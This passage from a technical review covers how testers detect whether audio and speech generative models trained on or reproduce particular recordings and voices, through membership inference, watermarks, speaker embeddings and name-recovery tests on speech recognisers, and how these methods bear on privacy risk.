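Suno agreed it had trained on GEMA's six songs, so GEMA didn't have to prove it. Other developers disclose little about their training data, and a musician whose songs never appear in a generator's output may still want to know whether the developer used them. Extraction can't answer that question, because a model can learn from a recording without reproducing it. Every training recording changes the model's weights slightly, but a guitar solo may only make the model a little better at predicting bent notes and distortion.

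Membership inference tests whether a recording was in the training set by checking whether the model performs slightly better on it than on similar recordings outside the set. A positive result is evidence that the developer trained the model on the recording, but it doesn't show that the model can reproduce the recording or that any user has received a copy.

### Comparing the model's errors

The simplest score is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For a token model and a recording of T tokens, it is

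loss(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

which is low when the model gave each correct token a high probability. For a diffusion model, the tester adds known noise ε to the recording's latent and measures how far the network's estimate is from ε. Too little noise makes the task easy for any recording, and too much makes it hard for all of them, so a moderate amount separates the groups best. The tester then calls a recording a member if its loss falls below a threshold.

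Some recordings are easier to predict than others, so this test needs controls too. Researchers usually report how well the scores separate members from controls in two ways:

- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen training recording looks more like a member than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- **The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate** is the share of training recordings that the test detects when its threshold lets through only 1% of unseen ones. Guessing gives 1%.

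The true-positive rate matters more for an accusation about a particular song. Suppose a label tests 1,000 recordings, 100 of which were in the training set. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900. If the true-positive rate is 17%, the test also correctly flags 17 of the 100. If the true-positive rate is 1.4%, it correctly flags only one or two, so most of the recordings it flags were not in the training set.

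### Single recordings and whole collections

In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) ran six such tests on each of four open models, using the official training data as members and the official test data as non-members. The table gives the best result of the six on each measure, and the number of recordings they needed when they pooled the evidence.

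| Model | Training data | Best AUC | Best true-positive rate at 1% | Recordings needed when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen (sound effects) | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 1.4% | 900 |
| FIGARO (music as notes) | 176,000 files | 0.52 | 1.2% | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 (sound, music and speech) | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 3.5% | 300 |
| TANGO (sound effects) | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 16.7% | 20 |

Only TANGO, which had by far the smallest collection of audio, gave a useful signal for single clips. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, also got results close to guessing on MuseGAN, an older model that composes notes. They expected a second version, trained on a tenth of the data for ten times as long, to be easier to test, but only 11% of the pieces that the test picked out were in its training set. That is again about what guessing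 would give, since only 10% of the pieces in the second test were in the training set, although the paper calls it worse than the first model's 50%.

Pooling works better because small differences add up. In dataset inference, the tester scores a whole collection, scores an equal number of comparable recordings that the developer didn't use, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would allow. Suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. With n recordings in each group, the difference in averages is typically d√(n/2) times its standard error. A one-sided test at the 1% level requires about 2.33, so

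n ≈ 2 (2.33 / d)².

An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to d ≈ 0.18 and n ≈ 340, and an AUC of 0.70 to d ≈ 0.74 and n ≈ 20. These are close to the measured figures for AudioLDM2 and TANGO. FIGARO fits badly, since its AUC would imply about 3,000 files instead of 300. This gap may exist because the pooled test combines several scores, but a slight difference between the training and test files could also have contributed.

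At ten seconds each, 900 clips last two and a half hours. Proboszcz and colleagues consider such numbers realistic for media companies but not for most individual artists. Cutting one album into 900 pieces wouldn't solve the problem, because clips from the same song are not independent. The owner also needs an equal number of comparable recordings that were certainly not in the training set, and these could be harder to find.

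### When the comparison group is different

Poorly matched controls can make a membership test appear to work when it is only detecting other differences between the recordings. If the training songs are mostly pop and the unseen ones mostly jazz, a difference in loss may only mean that pop is easier to predict. Controls released after the developer collected its data may have newer production styles. Length also affects loss, because a model has more context late in a long piece. Pooling recordings makes these problems worse, since even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough of them.

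Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, measured how much membership tests rely on differences between sets of recordings, using models that take in sound and answer in text. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, their membership test reached an AUC of 0.94 for one model. But a classifier that used only acoustic features such as pitch and loudness, and never queried the model, reached 0.998. Another, using only facts such as duration, file size and word count, perfectly separated the training recordings from the others. On two collections where such classifiers failed, the membership test's AUC also fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The test also separated two groups that had both been in the training set, with an AUC of 1.0, because they came from different collections.

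For music written as notes, *TS-RaMIA* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such differences by matching pieces for length and balancing composers across the data splits. After these corrections, an existing type of test based on the probability of the whole piece reached an AUC of only 0.563. TS-RaMIA instead uses the tokens for bar lines, positions within the bar and tempo, and focuses on the most extreme scores, on the theory that memorization shows up in a few places rather than throughout a piece. On a small model trained on piano performances, it reached an AUC of 0.826 and detected 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On NotaGen, which uses a different notation, the figures were 0.73 and 8.9%. These are among the better results for single pieces, but the method needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide.

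A method from May 2026 needs only the model's output and seems to do far better. In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use software to caption the track in question, then give that caption to the generator. A classifier trained on other generators compares the track with the output and predicts whether the track was in the training set. With the best of five audio encoders, the classifier was right for 97.1% to 98.6% of tracks, depending on the generator.

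But the members were existing recordings, while the non-members were songs that another AI model, Jam, had generated from the members' captions. The classifier receives an embedding of the track, so it could score well just by recognising AI-generated music. Two results suggest that it did. The best encoder was a neural codec, which is sensitive to fine acoustic artefacts, and ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy on AudioLDM2. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may come from how they built the controls. Their false-positive rate of 1.9% on Stable Audio Open therefore doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag a human recording that the developer never used, which a musician bringing a complaint would need to know.

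### Speech recordings and speakers

Choosing at random which recordings go into training is the best protection against mismatched groups. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,285 YouTube recordings, mostly of speech. They fine-tuned three audio language models on 640 and held back the rest. Classifiers that never queried the models were right 51% to 53% of the time, so the groups were well matched. Existing membership tests, adapted from text and video, reached an AUC of at most 0.52. A new test, which has the model write questions about a recording and measures its confidence in its own answers, reached 0.60 at best. When the test used the questions and answers from training instead, the AUC was about 0.82, but the owner of a recording wouldn't normally have those.

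Tests on text-to-speech models gave much stronger results. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 3,000 or 5,000 clips from a random selection of speakers. To test a single clip, they gave the model the clip and its transcript and had it generate speech with the same words. They then stretched the output in time to line up with the original and compared the two moment by moment. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The test still worked when the unseen clips came from speakers in the training set, so it was detecting more than whether the model had been trained on that speaker's voice.

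A speaker-level test checks whether any recording of a person was in the training set. *SLMIA-SR* (2023), which concerns speaker-recognition systems, defines the test so that the tester's clips need not be among the training recordings. Cai and colleagues compared the voice in the outputs with the voice in three real clips and reached AUCs of 0.84 to nearly 1. In one experiment, the AUC rose from about 0.87 with one clip to nearly 1 with seven to nine clips.

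These tests don't demonstrate extraction, because the tester supplied the voice and often the exact recording. The only evidence is the difference in results between members and non-members. The models had also just been fine-tuned on a small collection, which should make membership much easier to detect than in a model trained once on a very large one. Each speaker-level test drew its unseen voices from fewer than 50 people, too few to establish a 1% false-positive rate for new speakers.

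In CosyVoice2, one of the three models, evidence about the speaker came mainly from the acoustic decoder, which turns tokens into a spectrogram, and evidence about single clips came mainly from the part that predicts tokens. Fine-tuning only the decoder left the speaker test almost perfect but cut the single-clip AUC from 0.90 to 0.69. Fine-tuning only the token predictor left the single-clip AUC at 0.82 but cut the speaker AUC to 0.73. A developer who freezes one part may therefore reduce one kind of leak but leave most of the other.

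### Echoes, tones and watermarks

An owner who acts before training can make detection easier by adding a faint signal to the recordings and later looking for it in the model's output. Tralie, Amery and colleagues, in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, used one of the oldest methods, a very short echo:

x̂[n] = x[n] + 0.4 x[n − δ],

where x is the original and δ is the delay in samples. They used delays of 50 to 100 samples, or about one to two milliseconds, which listeners hardly notice. The echo multiplies the recording's spectrum by a regular ripple. Taking the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition, and an inverse Fourier transform then turns the ripple into a peak at δ.

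Researchers put the same echo in every training clip of drums, singing or guitar, and trained three kinds of model that re-render an input in the sound of the training set. The inputs had no added echo, but the outputs did, at the delay used in training. The echo was strongest in the simplest model and weakest in the largest, Dance Diffusion, which sometimes confused delays of 75 and 76. The echo was still detectable after the outputs were mixed with other tracks and then separated. It was also detectable when the pitch of 90% of the clips was randomly changed during training, although pitch changes move the echo. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a Dance Diffusion model already trained on clean audio, the echo came through less clearly.

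A secret mark also avoids much of the problem of finding matched controls. Suppose an owner randomly picks one of the 51 whole-number delays from 50 to 100. If the model never trained on the marked recordings, its outputs have a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of showing their strongest peak at that delay. This holds whatever the genre, date or length of the music.

Many modern watermarks don't survive training, because the model's codec removes them. Epple and colleagues fine-tuned MusicGen on about 4,000 short clips, half of them watermarked, and compared its output with that of a model fine-tuned on clean clips. AudioSeal, a neural watermark that listeners can't hear, gave an AUC of 0.49. Applying it 50 times raised the AUC to 0.71 but audibly damaged the music. A 10 Hz tone, too low to hear, also gave 0.71, but anyone could filter it out. An audible 440 Hz tone gave 0.78, or 0.68 with only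 a tenth of the clips marked. The prompts contained the marks too, so these figures measure how well the model continued a mark, not whether it would add one unprompted.

*LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the mark into a more abstract description of the sound. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, the method shifts all of them in one direction that encodes a 32-bit message, and a vocoder turns the result back into audio. After three generators were fine-tuned on 2,500 marked speech recordings, a detector correctly classified marked and unmarked output 84.5% to 100% of the time. An earlier watermark, AudioMarkNet, worked on one of the three and failed completely on the other two. The perfect scores were for SemanticVocoder, which was an easy case because the same vocoder had produced the marked recordings. On Spark-TTS, which generates speech as tokens,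 a stronger mark let the decoder recover 74% of the message bits, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because AudioMarkNet's decoder got 68% of its bits right on one model whose output its detector couldn't distinguish from unmarked audio.

In the echo experiments and the main LambdaMark tests, all the training or fine-tuning data carried a mark. A single artist's catalogue might be a thousandth of a commercial training set or much less, and none of these experiments shows that a mark would reappear in a model's output if so little of the data carried it.

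### Why a mark doesn't prove that a song was copied

A mark can reappear in a model's output because many training recordings share it. The model learns it as part of the general sound, as it might learn the reverb of a studio where a whole collection was recorded. A model trained on echo-marked drumming can add the echo to a rhythm that appears nowhere in its training data. The output would show that the marked collection influenced the model, but it would not meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization, which requires a substantial part of a particular recording.

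The mark also doesn't identify which song the developer used, unless the owner gave each song a different mark, in which case each mark would occur far less often in training. The model might also have learned the mark indirectly, for example if the developer trained it on the output of another model that had learned the mark. To show that a song was copied, the owner still has to find an output that matches it. A missing mark doesn't rule out training on the owner's songs, since the codec may have removed it. The method also can't help with unmarked recordings that developers have already collected.

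## Testing speech models for repeated speech and copied voices

Cai and colleagues got strong results for speech when detecting whether a recording was in the training data, but those results don't show whether the model copies it, so a tester still has to look for copies in the output. Generated speech can copy a training recording's words, its delivery (the pauses, pitch and sound of that one performance) or the speaker's voice. Each can occur without the others, so each needs its own test.

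| What the output copies | What to compare | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Transcripts | Stock phrases and text the user supplied |
| Delivery | Pauses, pitch, spectrograms, fingerprints | Features that most readings of the sentence share |
| Voice | Speaker embeddings | A voice the user supplied, or one the developer hired for the product |

Researchers have done far less testing for copying in speech models than in music models. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that converse and act by voice, cites extraction studies of language models to support its warning about memorization. Copying rates from music audits can't substitute for tests of speech models, because the two kinds of model differ in their training data, in how often recordings repeat, and in what the user supplies.

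### Matching the words

The test for repeated words resembles the usual test for text. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and a program removes punctuation and capitalization, then searches the training transcripts for long runs of the same words. The 50-token minimum from text research, also mentioned in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), works here because the program compares words rather than audio tokens.

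Requiring every word to match would miss many copies, because speech recognisers make mistakes. If a recogniser gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it transcribes a 40-word passage perfectly only 13% of the time. If it also transcribed the training recording, both transcripts are perfect less than 2% of the time. The recogniser may make the same mistakes on two nearly identical recordings, which makes an exact match more likely, but using edit distance and accepting, say, 36 matching words out of 40 is safer.

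Some long matches are still poor evidence of memorization. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a language model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and found that it reproduced the next 25 exactly for many of them, especially licences and other boilerplate. Speech has its own boilerplate, such as safety announcements and the notice at the start of a public-domain audiobook. A tester can count how many unrelated sources contain a matching phrase and discount the common ones. This can mislead for advertisements, because a hundred podcasts may contain the same recording, and a model could have memorized that recording even though its words are common.

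Text that the user supplied isn't evidence of memorization, so with a text-to-speech model only words beyond the script can count. For example, the model might receive half a sentence and then speak the other half as it appears in a training recording.

A dialogue model may have learned the words it speaks from text rather than from a recording. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the research lab Kyutai that listens and talks in real time. Kyutai built it on a language model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of text, and used text alone for half of the first stage of its speech training. If such a model recites a page of a novel, it may have learned the page from a written copy, so a tester has to compare its delivery with the narrator's to link the output to an audiobook.

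### Matching the delivery

Two people who read the same sentence pause in different places and raise their pitch by different amounts. The same person reading it twice will also vary these details. An output that repeats the details of one reading is therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than one that repeats only the words.

Pitch is easiest to compare in semitones, which remove the difference between a high voice and a low one. If f₁ is the pitch of the first syllable and f is the pitch of a later one, the interval between them is

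s = 12 log₂(f / f₁).

Suppose a woman's recording and an output in a man's voice have these pitches on four syllables:

| | Syllable 1 | Syllable 2 | Syllable 3 | Syllable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 200 Hz | 225 Hz | 180 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Output | 100 Hz | 112 Hz | 90 Hz | 76 Hz |
| Recording, in semitones | 0 | +2.0 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| Output, in semitones | 0 | +2.0 | −1.8 | −4.8 |

The two pitch contours have almost the same shape, an octave apart. But pitch usually falls at the end of an English statement, so a match over four syllables is weak evidence of copying. The tester needs other readings of the same words as controls. VCTK, a collection of 110 English speakers that Cai and colleagues used, is convenient because every speaker read from the same standard passage. If a tester suspects in advance that the output copies one of the 110 readings, that reading has only a 1 in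 110 chance of being the closest to the output by accident.

Pauses can be more distinctive. Suppose a passage has eight pauses, and when someone reads it, each pause has a one in five chance of lasting within 50 milliseconds of the same pause in the training recording. If pauses varied independently, all eight would match by chance about once in 390,000 readings. The true chance is higher, because a slow reader lengthens every pause, but eight close matches would still be hard to explain without memorization.

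To compare the sound itself, a program has to line up the two recordings. Dynamic time warping does this by finding the cheapest way to pair their frames in order. If d(i, j) is the difference between frame i of the recording and frame j of the output, the cheapest pairing up to that point costs

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ].

Cai and colleagues measured how much the alignment matters by repeating their membership test on single clips with four methods:

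| Alignment | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 0.5 (guessing) |
| Stretching the whole output to the recording's length | 0.70 |
| Shifting the output by a fixed time | 0.81 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.90 |

The choice of features mattered about as much. The AUC was 0.67 with mel spectrograms and 0.90 with WavLM, a network that was trained on unlabelled speech and represents each short frame in detail. These figures show which comparisons detect traces of a training recording, not how often models copy one.

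Warping removes timing differences that help to identify a reading, so a tester checking for copying should keep the list of paired frames. If the output has the same timing as the recording, frame 100 pairs with frame 100, frame 200 with frame 200, and so on. A new reading of the same words runs ahead of the recording in some places and behind it in others.

When given the whole recording, the model could also copy the delivery from the prompt. A cleaner test supplies only the opening and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the recording. Cai and colleagues tried this too, along with two other prompts that supplied an incomplete or noisy recording. These three prompts gave AUCs between 0.69 and 0.75 and detection rates of 3% to 10% for training clips at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 28% for the full recording. Part of the drop may be because a shorter output leaves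 less to compare.

Long clips with little silence make the best targets. The AUC was 0.94 for clips with less than 20% silence and 0.75 for those with more than 60%. Silence sounds much the same in every recording, so it adds nothing to a comparison.

Audio fingerprints are useful when a model reproduces the recording almost exactly, including any background music. They are likely to miss a new performance of the same words, just as they miss a re-sung chorus.

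### Moshi and its most repeated clip

Défossez and colleagues provide a rare direct count of copied speech. They used fingerprints to find audio that recurred in Moshi's training data, then chose the most frequent clip that was long enough (16 seconds, or about 40 words at an ordinary speaking rate) and easy to recognise. They generated 100,000 outputs from the model and counted how many reproduced the clip.

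They first searched for copies by transcript and by sound, and found more by transcript. People then checked every candidate and kept only the exact matches. Moshi's audio tokens would have been a poor basis for the search. When Kyutai decoded speech from its codec, shifted it by 40 milliseconds and encoded it again, only 48% of the first-layer tokens and 15% of the eighth-layer tokens stayed the same.

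| Training data | Prompt | Temperature | Outputs that copied the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | None | 0 | 0% |
| All recordings | None | 0.6 | 0.13% |
| All recordings | None | 0.8 | 0.19% |
| All recordings | None | 1.0 | 0.16% |
| All recordings | First 3 seconds of the clip | 0 | 100% |
| All recordings | First 3 seconds of the clip | 0.8 | 98.4% |
| Frequent clips removed | None, or the first 3 seconds | 0 or 0.8 | 0% |

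Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the 0% and 100% in those rows each represent a single result. The other rows are more informative. At a temperature of 0.8, the model produced the clip about once in every 530 outputs without a prompt. When given the first 3 seconds, it almost always generated the remaining 13.

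Both rates are for the most repeated clip that suited the test, so they don't describe an average recording. The search covered only that clip, and the model may have reproduced others, so the total share of copied outputs may be higher than 0.19%.

Removing frequent clips before training reduced the rate from 98.4% to zero out of 100,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.003%. This doesn't show how many repetitions are safe. The filter removed every segment that resembled audio with roughly ten or more matches, instead of keeping one copy, so the new model had probably never trained on the clip. Audio that recurred only a few times could have stayed in the training set, and the test didn't check whether the model copied any of it.

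The version of Moshi that Kyutai fine-tuned for conversation produced no copies in any reported test, with or without the 3-second prompt. The paper mentions only 1,000 outputs for this version. At the original rate of 0.19%, 1,000 unprompted outputs would still have a 15% chance of containing no copies, so the prompted runs are more useful evidence. Défossez and colleagues also warn that someone might be able to undo the effect of fine-tuning. The model could still hold the clip even if it no longer produces it in conversation.

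Their paper points out that a speech model can reproduce a speaker's pitch and tone or a background melody as well as the words. The rates don't separate these, so they can't show how often the model repeated the words in a different voice.

### Speaker embeddings and the equal error rate

A test for copied voices can use the same method as speaker verification, which banks and phones use to check who is talking. The method uses a network trained to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person, whatever the person says. Two recordings count as the same voice if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold.

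A strict threshold might wrongly reject 100 of 1,000 pairs of recordings from the same person and wrongly accept 5 of 1,000 pairs from different people. As the threshold loosens, the first number falls and the second rises until both are, say, 36. The equal error rate is the error rate at that point, here 3.6%. *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) reports an equal error rate of 3.61% for a system that was standard at the time.

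A low equal error rate doesn't guarantee that the scores agree with human hearing. Developers of voice-cloning systems often choose an embedding network by its verification performance, but *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how well that performance reflects finer judgments of similarity. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. An output could therefore score as a match because it has a speaker's timbre, even if it lacks the habits of speech that friends would recognise.

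Short clips give unstable embeddings, so it is better to generate several sentences in each voice. Cai and colleagues got better results by joining the sentences before computing the embedding than by averaging separate embeddings. On the hardest model to test, this raised the AUC of their speaker-level test from 0.77 to 0.84.

### Searching thousands of voices

Speaker verification compares a recording with one claimed identity, while a memorization test compares each output with everyone in the training set. Suppose that a threshold has a false-match rate of 0.1%, which sounds strict, and that the training set has 10,000 speakers. An output in an entirely new voice would then produce

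10,000 × 0.001 = 10

chance matches on average. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. At the threshold that gives the 3.61% equal error rate, there would be about 361.

To keep the chance of any false match at 5% per output, the false-match rate r for each comparison must satisfy

1 − (1 − r)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.0005%, or 1 in 195,000.

With 100,000 speakers, it would have to be ten times lower again. The threshold must therefore get stricter as the reference set grows, so the test misses more real copies.

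Some people sound alike, which the calculation ignores by treating comparisons as independent. Sholokhov and colleagues studied impostors chosen as the closest match in a large crowd rather than at random. They measured the effect with up to 1,000 impostors and extrapolated to larger crowds. They estimate that a system that accepts a random stranger 1% of the time may accept the closest of 100,000 strangers about half the time. Recording more sentences would not reliably rule out such a similar voice.

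A tester can avoid estimating tiny error rates by setting the threshold as in the MixAudio audit, from the nearest-match scores of speakers who were not in the training set. If 5% of those speakers pass the threshold, about 50 of 1,000 outputs should pass even if the model copies no voices, and listeners can check the outputs that pass.

The listeners need instructions on what to compare. *VoiceStar* (2025), which evaluates a voice-cloning system, asked people to consider timbre, accent, speaking style and recording condition. Recording condition is relevant to cloning because the output should match the sample in every respect, but it could mislead listeners in a test for copied voices, since two strangers recorded in the same room would seem more alike.

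### When a copied voice is evidence of memorization

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes models that can imitate a person from a three-second sample, even if that person was not in the training data, so a match to a supplied voice is not evidence of memorization. A better test is whether the model produces a training speaker's voice without being given a sample.

This can happen in systems that invent a voice from a description, draw one at random, or start talking without a prompt. A suitable test has these steps:

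1. Before training, randomly divide the available speakers into two equal groups, and train only on one. If the model already exists, find unseen speakers with similar accents, ages and microphones.
2. Generate voices without a sample, using neutral descriptions and sentences that don't occur in the training data. Test prompts that contain a speaker's name separately.
3. Group outputs that share a voice, so that one default voice doesn't count many times.
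4. For each remaining voice, find the most similar speaker in the two groups combined.
5. Play the closest pairs to listeners, mixed with pairs of recordings from one person and pairs from people who merely sound alike.

If training on particular people makes no difference, the closest speaker should come from the training group about half the time. For 200 generated voices, that is about 100, and the count would usually fall between 86 and 114 by chance. A count of 130 would be very strong evidence that training made the generated voices more like those of the training speakers, even if no single output is close enough to call a copy.

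For systems that always need a voice sample, the tester can supply one from a speaker outside the training set and check whether the output is closer to someone in the training set than to the sample.

Défossez and colleagues ran a related test on Moshi, whose intended voice comes from one hired actor. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic user, then compared the voice in each of Moshi's later segments with the voices in Moshi's first segment and the user's first segment. Moshi's voice was closer to its own first segment in 98.7% of cases and to the user's in 1.3%, and it didn't drift over the conversations. This suggests that Moshi rarely imitates the user. The test can't detect a switch to a third person's voice, because that voice could still be closer to Moshi's than to the user's.

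### Tests of invented voices

Researchers who build systems to invent voices have reason to check for copies, since a copied voice isn't new. In *Speaker Generation*, Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021) tested TacoSpawn, a Google system that learns the distribution of speakers' voices and draws new ones from it. They compared the distance from each invented voice to the nearest training voice with the distance from each training voice to the nearest other training voice. If the system copied its training speakers, the invented voices would be unusually close to them.

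| Training set | Training voice to nearest training voice | Invented voice to nearest training voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,230 US speakers, public data | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1,468 speakers with several accents | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1,100 US speakers | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The match is very close, so TacoSpawn didn't generally reproduce training voices. But these are medians, which would look the same even if 11 of 1,100 invented voices were identical to a training speaker's. The smallest distances would have been a better test for rare copies.

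The comparison used synthetic speech on both sides because the embeddings also respond to reverb, channel noise and synthesis artefacts. On the set with several accents, a training speaker's synthetic voice was typically 0.27 from that speaker's real recordings but 0.17 from the nearest other synthetic voice. A tester who compared outputs with real recordings could therefore miss a copied voice because of the artefacts alone. Passing the training recordings and the controls through the model's own codec or vocoder should reduce this problem.

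Even then, the margin is small. In early experiments with the 1,100 speakers, Stanton and colleagues found an average distance of 0.15 between embeddings of one synthetic speaker reading two different sets of texts, and a typical distance of 0.20 to the nearest other speaker. A listener would therefore need to judge many individual cases.

*PromptSpeaker* (2023), which presents a system that creates voices from written descriptions, gives a rule for telling copied voices from new ones. It measures the distance between two synthetic samples of the same training speaker and the distance between neighbouring training speakers. An invented voice counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training voice is similar to the same-speaker distance, and as new if it is similar to the distance between neighbours. This rule could give a rate of copied voices if it were applied to each output instead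 of to an average.

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) compared 100 invented voices with the 10 speakers behind them. Each invented voice's highest similarity to any of those speakers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, which the paper takes as a sign of variety. Whether the voice at 0.97 is a copy depends on how high two recordings of the same person score on the same network.

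Other studies added listeners. *Creating New Voices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) generated 120 American voices and had people rate how different each sounded from its nearest training voices. On average, the new voices differed more from their nearest training voices than the training voices did from their own closest matches. *VoxGenesis* (2024) retrieved the three most similar speech segments for each generated voice and asked 20 people how likely it was that they came from the same speaker. It is right to search before listening, because nobody could remember thousands of voices well enough to notice a copy unaided.

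There is also indirect evidence that speech models retain something about particular speakers. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) tried to stop StyleTTS2, an open voice-cloning model, from imitating chosen people, and found that speakers from the training data were harder to suppress than unseen ones. This fits Cai and colleagues' strong speaker-level results, but neither experiment measured how often a training speaker's voice appears when nobody asks for it.

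## Judging the privacy risk to people whose voices were recorded

The privacy risk to people in a training set depends on how often a model copies the training data, what a copy would disclose, and who could obtain it. Much of the evidence comes from speech recognisers, which are trained on recordings of people but output text.

### What a recording discloses

A recorded phone call can reveal what the caller said, who the caller is, and things the caller never mentioned, such as an accent or an illness. *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (2024), for example, describes networks that learned to detect speech disorders from recordings of 1,979 people.

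Deleting names from the transcript doesn't change the sound, so anyone who knows the caller or has another recording of the same voice may still recognise it. Data computed from the sound can also identify the speaker. *Voice Agents* cites work that recovered identifying information from speech tokens whose transcripts looked harmless. In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) identified the speaker of a training recording from its gradient, the adjustment to the model's weights that training computes from that recording. This matters for systems in which phones keep their recordings and send only gradients to a central server.

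Distorting the sound may not hide the words either. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) tested methods that scramble or blur speech to protect privacy. Against one of them, the strongest speech recogniser still recovered 62% of the names and similar terms that also occurred in its training data.

### Names recovered from speech recognisers

Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, devised a fill-in-the-blank test for recognisers. They trained one on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and took roughly 9,600 training recordings in which a name follows the word "mister". They replaced each name with silence or noise and had the model transcribe the result. The model often filled the gap with a name, and sometimes with the right one. These are the results for silence:

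| Recording with the name silenced | Right name | Any name from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training recording | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Training sentence in a synthetic voice | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Unseen recording | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| Unseen sentence in a synthetic voice | 1.9% | 35.8% |

The gap between 11.8% and 0.9% is good evidence of memorization. The right-hand column is much weaker evidence, because the model had learned that a name usually follows "mister" and produced one almost as often for unseen recordings. With a synthetic voice, the model did no better on training sentences than on unseen ones, so the few correct names there were probably lucky guesses.

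The attack therefore works best for someone who already has the original recording with only the name missing. An attacker could have such a recording if an organisation published interviews with the names bleeped out and trained a recogniser on the originals. The length of the bleep also helps the attacker. When Amid and colleagues replaced each name with a silence of fixed length, rather than one as long as the name, the model restored about 6% of names instead of 11.8%.

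Many newer recognisers start with an encoder that learns from audio without transcripts. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) showed in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* that these encoders can leak names too. The researchers fine-tuned one to transcribe speech, using only recordings without names after titles like "mister". The fine-tuned model restored the right name in about 1.5% of roughly 1,000 recordings from the encoder's earlier training.

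The model restored none of the names in about 80 unseen recordings, but that is a weak control, since a rate of 1.5% would also give zero about 30% of the time. Removing the names from the encoder's training audio as well was a more convincing test. The rate fell to between 0% and 0.3%, although the model still filled in some name about as often as before.

An attacker can also discard doubtful answers. When Jagielski and colleagues replaced the name with silence, ignoring transcripts that skipped the gap raised the share of correct answers from about 1% to about 8%, so most of the remaining answers were still wrong.

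Real recordings make memorization hard to measure in a good recogniser, because it transcribes unseen speech almost as well. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, got around this by adding synthetic recordings of seven random words at four times normal speed. A model that had never trained on such recordings got nearly every character wrong, so an accurate transcript had to come from memory. They ranked each added recording against 20,000 similar unseen ones by transcription error and computed

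exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank),

which is about 14.3 for first place and 1 for a place in the middle. In a model with 600 million parameters, recordings that occurred 16 times almost always came first. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports an average exposure of 4.8 for recordings that occurred just once, which corresponds to the top 1 in 28. Ordinary speech is far less unusual, so these figures show what a large recogniser can retain, not what it typically does.

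Removing names before training was the most reliable defence in both name-recovery studies, but a developer has to know what to remove. Jagielski and colleagues also tried deleting frequently repeated phrases, which helped little because most names weren't repeated often enough. Amid and colleagues silenced random words and added background noise during training. This cut name recovery from 11.8% to 0.3% when an attacker replaced the name with silence, but only from 7.9% to 5.9% when the attacker replaced it with noise. The same defence worked better on pretrained encoders, where recovery using noise fell to 0.3% or less.

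### Weighing the risk for each speaker

Suppose a hospital wants to release a speech recogniser trained on recordings of 5,000 patients. In ordinary use, the model might fill a gap in someone's dictation with a patient's surname. That discloses little, because the rest of the sentence comes from the user. For generated speech, the nearest figure is the rate of about 0.2% at which Moshi reproduced a clip without a prompt. That clip was heavily repeated in the training data, so a patient recorded once should face a much lower risk.

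Deliberate extraction matters more, especially if outsiders can download the model, fine-tune it and query it as often as they like. The same vulnerability is less dangerous if only a few employees can use the model.

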